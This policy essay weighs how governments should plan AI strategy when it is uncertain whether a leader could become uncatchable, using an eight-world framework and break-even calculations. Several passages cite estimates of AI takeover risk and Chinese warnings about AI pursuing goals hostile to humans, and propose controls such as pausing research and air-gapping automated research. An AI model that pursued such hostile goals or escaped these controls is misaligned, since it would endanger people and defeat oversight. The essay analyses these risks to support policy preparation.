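Governments have to decide how fast to develop AI, what to restrict and whom to negotiate with before anyone knows whether a leader could become impossible to catch. If so, a country that came second might never recover. Otherwise, a government that took enormous risks to come first would have gained an advantage of only several months.

### Eight possible worlds

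The *Foreign Affairs* article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026) offers a way to plan under this uncertainty. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman is a law student who has built AI systems for the government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain uneven and limited for a long time, whether breakthroughs will be hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or mostly adopting and copying what others invent. Each question has two possible answers, so together they give eight possible worlds.

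| World | AI progress | Copying | Is China racing? | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Yes | Consider a crash programme, tighten export controls, talk to China about loss of control |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | No | Protect the lead, slow down where safety requires it, share access with allies |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Yes | Keep racing, mainly for defence, and prepare for AI-enabled attacks |
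| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or to block others |
| Five | Limited | Hard | Yes | Fund long-term research and manufacturing, spread AI through industry and the military |
| Six | Limited | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for medicine, education and safety |
| Seven | Limited | Easy | Yes | Finance American systems abroad, release or license safe versions |
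| Eight | Limited | Easy | No | Make American and allied systems the world's default |

An uncatchable leader is the extreme case of World One. Sullivan and Feldman call it the "limiting case" of hard copying, in which recursive self-improvement makes a lead reinforce itself until catching up is effectively impossible. They test strategy against this case but do not assume it will happen.

In World One, they write, the United States might have to consider a second Manhattan Project, with public money, military secrecy and perhaps wider use of a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The government would have to choose between one central project, which is easier to secure, and several competing laboratories, which might get results sooner. It would also have to protect model weights, training data and data centres from theft and sabotage. An agreement with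 China on mutual restraint would be plausible but fragile. If the United States reached superintelligence first, it would have little time to decide whether to stop others from doing the same.

The decision whether to stop rivals would hardly arise in the extreme case, because a leader that nobody can catch does not need to stop anyone. It matters when a follower is behind but can still catch up.

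World Two could also have an uncatchable leader, but the advice for it is almost the opposite. With no rival close behind, the United States could slow down by itself to work on safety. But Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so World Two might not last long.

The answers can also change over time. If leaders stopped selling their best models, for example, a government could be in World Three one year and World One the next. And if RAND's model is correct and wide use and reinvestment can widen a lead without recursive self-improvement, a follower could also fall far behind in World Five or Six, though more slowly.

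### Plan on it, ignore it or prepare for it

Some Americans want to base strategy on the extreme case. They reason, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that American economic and military dominance will disappear if China gains a decisive advantage in AI, so the United States must reach superhuman AI first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how a government project might work, notes that a congressional commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI. It also claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. If so, a crash programme would also speed up China's AI until the laboratories were secure, so securing them would have to take priority over moving faster.

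Others think the extreme case should have little influence on policy. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI development has no finish line and that rivals can copy each advance. As evidence, it estimates that the American lead shrank from 12–14 months to two to three while the United States was tightening export controls. Most measurements show a longer lead, and even a short one would matter more if progress sped up. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, objects that a very intelligent system would still need experiments and access to the world to learn anything new. That objection is stronger for medicine or manufacturing than for software.

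Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict chip export controls make sense only if superintelligence is near, and otherwise shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market. This conditional argument is reasonable, but the article also claims that progress has plateaued, which is hard to reconcile with the acceleration METR found at Anthropic.

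Sullivan and Feldman recommend preparing for the extreme case without assuming it. Policymakers would choose the world they think most likely and test each policy against it. They would then ask which policies also work in other worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do serious damage if their first guess was wrong. The government would keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and its intelligence agencies would watch for evidence that the odds had changed.

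Most countries cannot compete in the AI race. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, writes that if AI still requires enormous resources and begins to improve itself rapidly, powers such as India, Japan and the European Union will never catch up. He also warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from models or compute during a dispute. To prepare, these countries mostly need to secure access to AI systems built by others and make sure that no single supplier can withdraw it.

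### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what someone has to believe to favour a crash programme. Racing pays only if:

p × Δ × V > k × L + C

Here p is the probability that the winner would be impossible to catch, and Δ is how much racing raises a country's chance of being that winner. V is the value of winning instead of losing to the rival. On the other side, k is how much racing raises the chance of catastrophe, L is the loss from a catastrophe, and C covers other losses, such as money spent and damaged alliances.

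The table uses invented numbers for illustration. It leaves out C and shows the most that racing could raise the chance of catastrophe and still break even.

| Probability of an uncatchable lead | Gain in the chance of winning | Limit if catastrophe is as bad as losing | Limit if catastrophe is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 5 points | 0.25 points | 0.125 points |
| 20 percent | 5 points | 1 point | 0.5 points |
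| 20 percent | 20 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 50 percent | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |

These limits are low compared with some estimates of the danger. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50 percent if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies. If a more careful pace reduced the risk only from 50 percent to 40, racing would add 10 points, which is the limit in the last row. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely at any speed would get a very different answer.

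Greater confidence in the extreme case does not always justify racing. Even if the winner were certain to gain an uncatchable lead, racing that raised the chance of winning by 5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 10 would be worthwhile only if losing were more than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

Δ is probably small for a country that is already well ahead. Astral Codex Ten makes essentially the same point when it argues that safety rules would barely affect who wins. The rival's response could make Δ even smaller. Suppose a crash programme would raise the leader's chance of winning from 75 percent to 95, but the rival starts one too and the leader ends up at 80. The gain is 5 points instead of 20, and two rushed projects could now go wrong.

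V is also in dispute. *China won't win the AI race* asks how much worse a Chinese victory would be, since AI could help any government, including an American one, entrench its power through surveillance and coercion. People who see little difference between the possible winners should give V a low value, and those who expect the rival to impose a permanent dictatorship should give it a very high one.

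The calculation changes if superintelligence is dangerous even when followers can catch up. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance of superintelligence but only a 10 percent chance of an uncatchable lead. Racing would then add danger in four times as many cases as it could win a permanent lead. With V and L equal, racing would be worthwhile only if it added more than four points to the chance of winning for every point it added to the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence. But the formula omits the benefits of a temporary lead, such as higher income and better cyberdefences, which would favour racing.

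### How the belief changes behaviour

A government that expects the winner to be uncatchable has a reason to race even if it would prefer that nobody raced. It also has a reason to hide its progress and to stop a rival that seems about to win. Each of these responses can make the others more likely.

Racing can continue even when the lead is large. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Qian thinks Americans often treat Chinese resources as if they were capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that does little for frontier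 AI without advanced chips. One possible answer is that the lead is large enough when Gan's catch-up time is comfortably longer than the planned slowdown.

The belief can also lead a follower to start racing. According to Sullivan and Feldman, whether China races depends partly on how fast Beijing thinks AI is progressing and how hard it thinks catching up would be. An American crash programme would be evidence on both. A speaker quoted in *Gwern on creating your own AI race* claims that something similar has already happened with chips: the Biden administration restricted exports because it wrongly thought human-level AI was close, and the restrictions united Chinese companies behind building their own supply chain. The restrictions may have increased China's determination, but its chip production is still far behind.

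Secrecy makes it harder for rivals to tell a modest lead from a decisive one. In *The Age Of AI Scrambles Strategy*, Gardels credits the absence of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union to regular contact and arms control talks, which gave each side some certainty about the other's intentions and forces. If an AI leader hides its best systems, its rival loses that certainty and may assume the worst, even if the hidden systems are unremarkable.

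*Please don't win the AI race* illustrates the danger with a scenario that reverses the usual roles. China's public models are six months ahead of America's, informants report rumours that China has far better ones, and Beijing refuses to discuss AI. Members of Congress begin to think that the United States could win a war now but not after China has superintelligence. An early war can appeal to them even without proof that China's lead will be permanent.

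### Whether China is racing

Chinese statements from late 2026 are mixed on Sullivan and Feldman's third question. On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article does not call for a slowdown. Some readers may also take the article as the journal's own view.

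Three days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must stay involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement on military decisions.

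Chinese companies speak openly about recursive self-improvement, which Tencent's chief AI scientist calls "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that these companies increasingly expect human-level AI but not superintelligence. If so, they may be competing for customers without believing that the leader would be impossible to catch.

Senior Chinese advisers have rejected American calls to slow frontier AI research. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*), Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Depending on how regulators read it, that exception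 could cover some forms of recursive self-improvement. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, but also called for mandatory incident reporting.

ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) describes a sceptical essay by the scholar Jiang Yuhao, who argues that enormous spending on AI has produced few productivity gains outside the technology industry. A government that agreed with Jiang would put its money into applications instead of a race to superintelligence.

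These statements suggest that leading Chinese companies are racing as far as their chips allow, and that Chinese officials share some American worries about the dangers but will not slow down at America's request. None of the statements describes a state crash programme. Sullivan and Feldman allow for such a middle course, and say it would raise the odds of China following closely or unexpectedly closing the gap.

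### The cost of waiting

The main argument against ignoring the extreme case is that if a lead did become uncatchable, a government that had waited for proof would get it too late to act. In RAND's simulations, late intervention rarely stopped a self-reinforcing technology lead. Chan and colleagues add that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build. They cite tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

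Racing can also cause irreversible harm, through a war or a loss of control, so irreversibility alone does not show which risk to take, though it does make early evidence valuable. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncatchable lead has a probability of 20 percent, and that racing now, rather than only after warning signs appear, adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning and 3 to the chance of catastrophe. If winning and avoiding catastrophe matter equally, the expected benefit of racing now is 4 points (20 percent of 20) and the expected harm is 3, a net gain of 1 point.

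Suppose the signs appear in 70 percent of cases where the danger is real and 10 percent of cases where it is not, and a late start achieves 60 percent of the benefit. Waiting then gains 1.7 points and loses 0.7, for a net gain of 1, the same as racing immediately. If racing adds 4 points of risk instead of 3, racing immediately gains nothing, while waiting still gains 0.8. But if the signs come so late that racing achieves only a fifth of the benefit, waiting leads to a small loss. Preparation is therefore a real alternative to racing only if governments can detect the signs early and act on them quickly.

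### Measures that help in most worlds

Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to slow or direct it, and prepare society for its effects. Most of their proposals would be useful whether or not a lead could become permanent. The table applies five of these proposals to different outcomes, with entries inferred from Chan and colleagues' arguments.

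| Measure | If a lead could become uncatchable | If followers keep up | If progress levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reports on automated research | Gives earlier warning | Shows what rivals may soon be able to do | Gives grounds for relaxing controls |
| Independent tests before companies use a model internally | Finds faults before the model builds its successor | Does the same at more companies | Still finds security problems |
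| Means to pause particular research in data centres | Could stop a runaway loop | Works only if several countries have them | Seldom needed |
| Incident sharing between countries | Makes a rival less likely to mistake an accident for an attack | Warns others of faults they may soon face | Helps with ordinary cyber incidents |
| Defences against biological and cyber attacks | Limits the harm from misuse | Matters most, since many groups will have the tools | Protects against existing AI |

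Current reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or do not specify what companies must measure. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could place independent auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at power plants. They also propose limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period, keeping some automated research on networks with no outside connection, and running war games of an intelligence explosion. They want governments to prepare ways to verify international agreements in advance.

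These powers could do harm. Chan and colleagues warn that a government might use badly designed rules to slow every company except its favourite. Slowing research would also postpone medical and scientific benefits. Reporting and incident sharing are less likely to cause these harms than a power to stop research, so they are easier to adopt while the extreme case remains uncertain.

Other policies suit only some worlds, and some of these policies are hard to undo. Releasing a model's weights could help American systems spread in World Seven, but nobody can recall those weights if the world turns out to be World One. The same is true of advanced chips once a rival has them. Export controls are easier to reverse, although lifting them would not dismantle any domestic industry China had built in response. A crash programme could be the hardest to reverse, since a rival might not believe it had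 stopped.

### Signs that should change the plan

Sullivan and Feldman suggest watching progress at the frontier, how quickly others replicate new capabilities, and Chinese investment. Chan and colleagues list more detailed measurements, most of which only the developers can make. The following signs would be most relevant to an uncatchable lead.

| Sign | Worrying change | What outsiders can see now |
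|---|---|---|
| Software progress with a fixed amount of compute | Each doubling takes less time than the last | Rough estimates |
| AI's share of research | AI does nearly everything, including choosing what to study | Figures that companies publish about themselves |
| Followers' calendar lag | It grows over several generations of models | Public models only |
| Time between internal use and release | It grows while progress speeds up | Very little |
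| Research spending | More goes to running AI researchers, and experiments no longer limit them | Very little |

A growing capability gap is not on the list because the gap can widen while the calendar lag stays the same or shrinks. The lag is better evidence, but it takes time to observe. If a follower needs a year to match a new model, outsiders cannot confirm the lag until the year is over.

OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which thezvi mentions in *AI #197* as a possible aid to pacing the frontier. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a falling score means improvement. OpenAI would track it for base models, which have not had the later training that teaches them to reason and follow instructions. The score would therefore miss much of what developers now work on. Qian cites a projection that this later training would take 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's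 combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5 percent in early 2024.

Governments would need to agree in advance on how to respond to each sign, because they could have little time. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of a tenfold acceleration, the pace of progress has more than doubled after about ten and a half months of full automation. A government that waited for that sign would have less than seven months before progress was ten times as fast as today. With an r of 1.1 instead of about 1.4, it would have more than two years.
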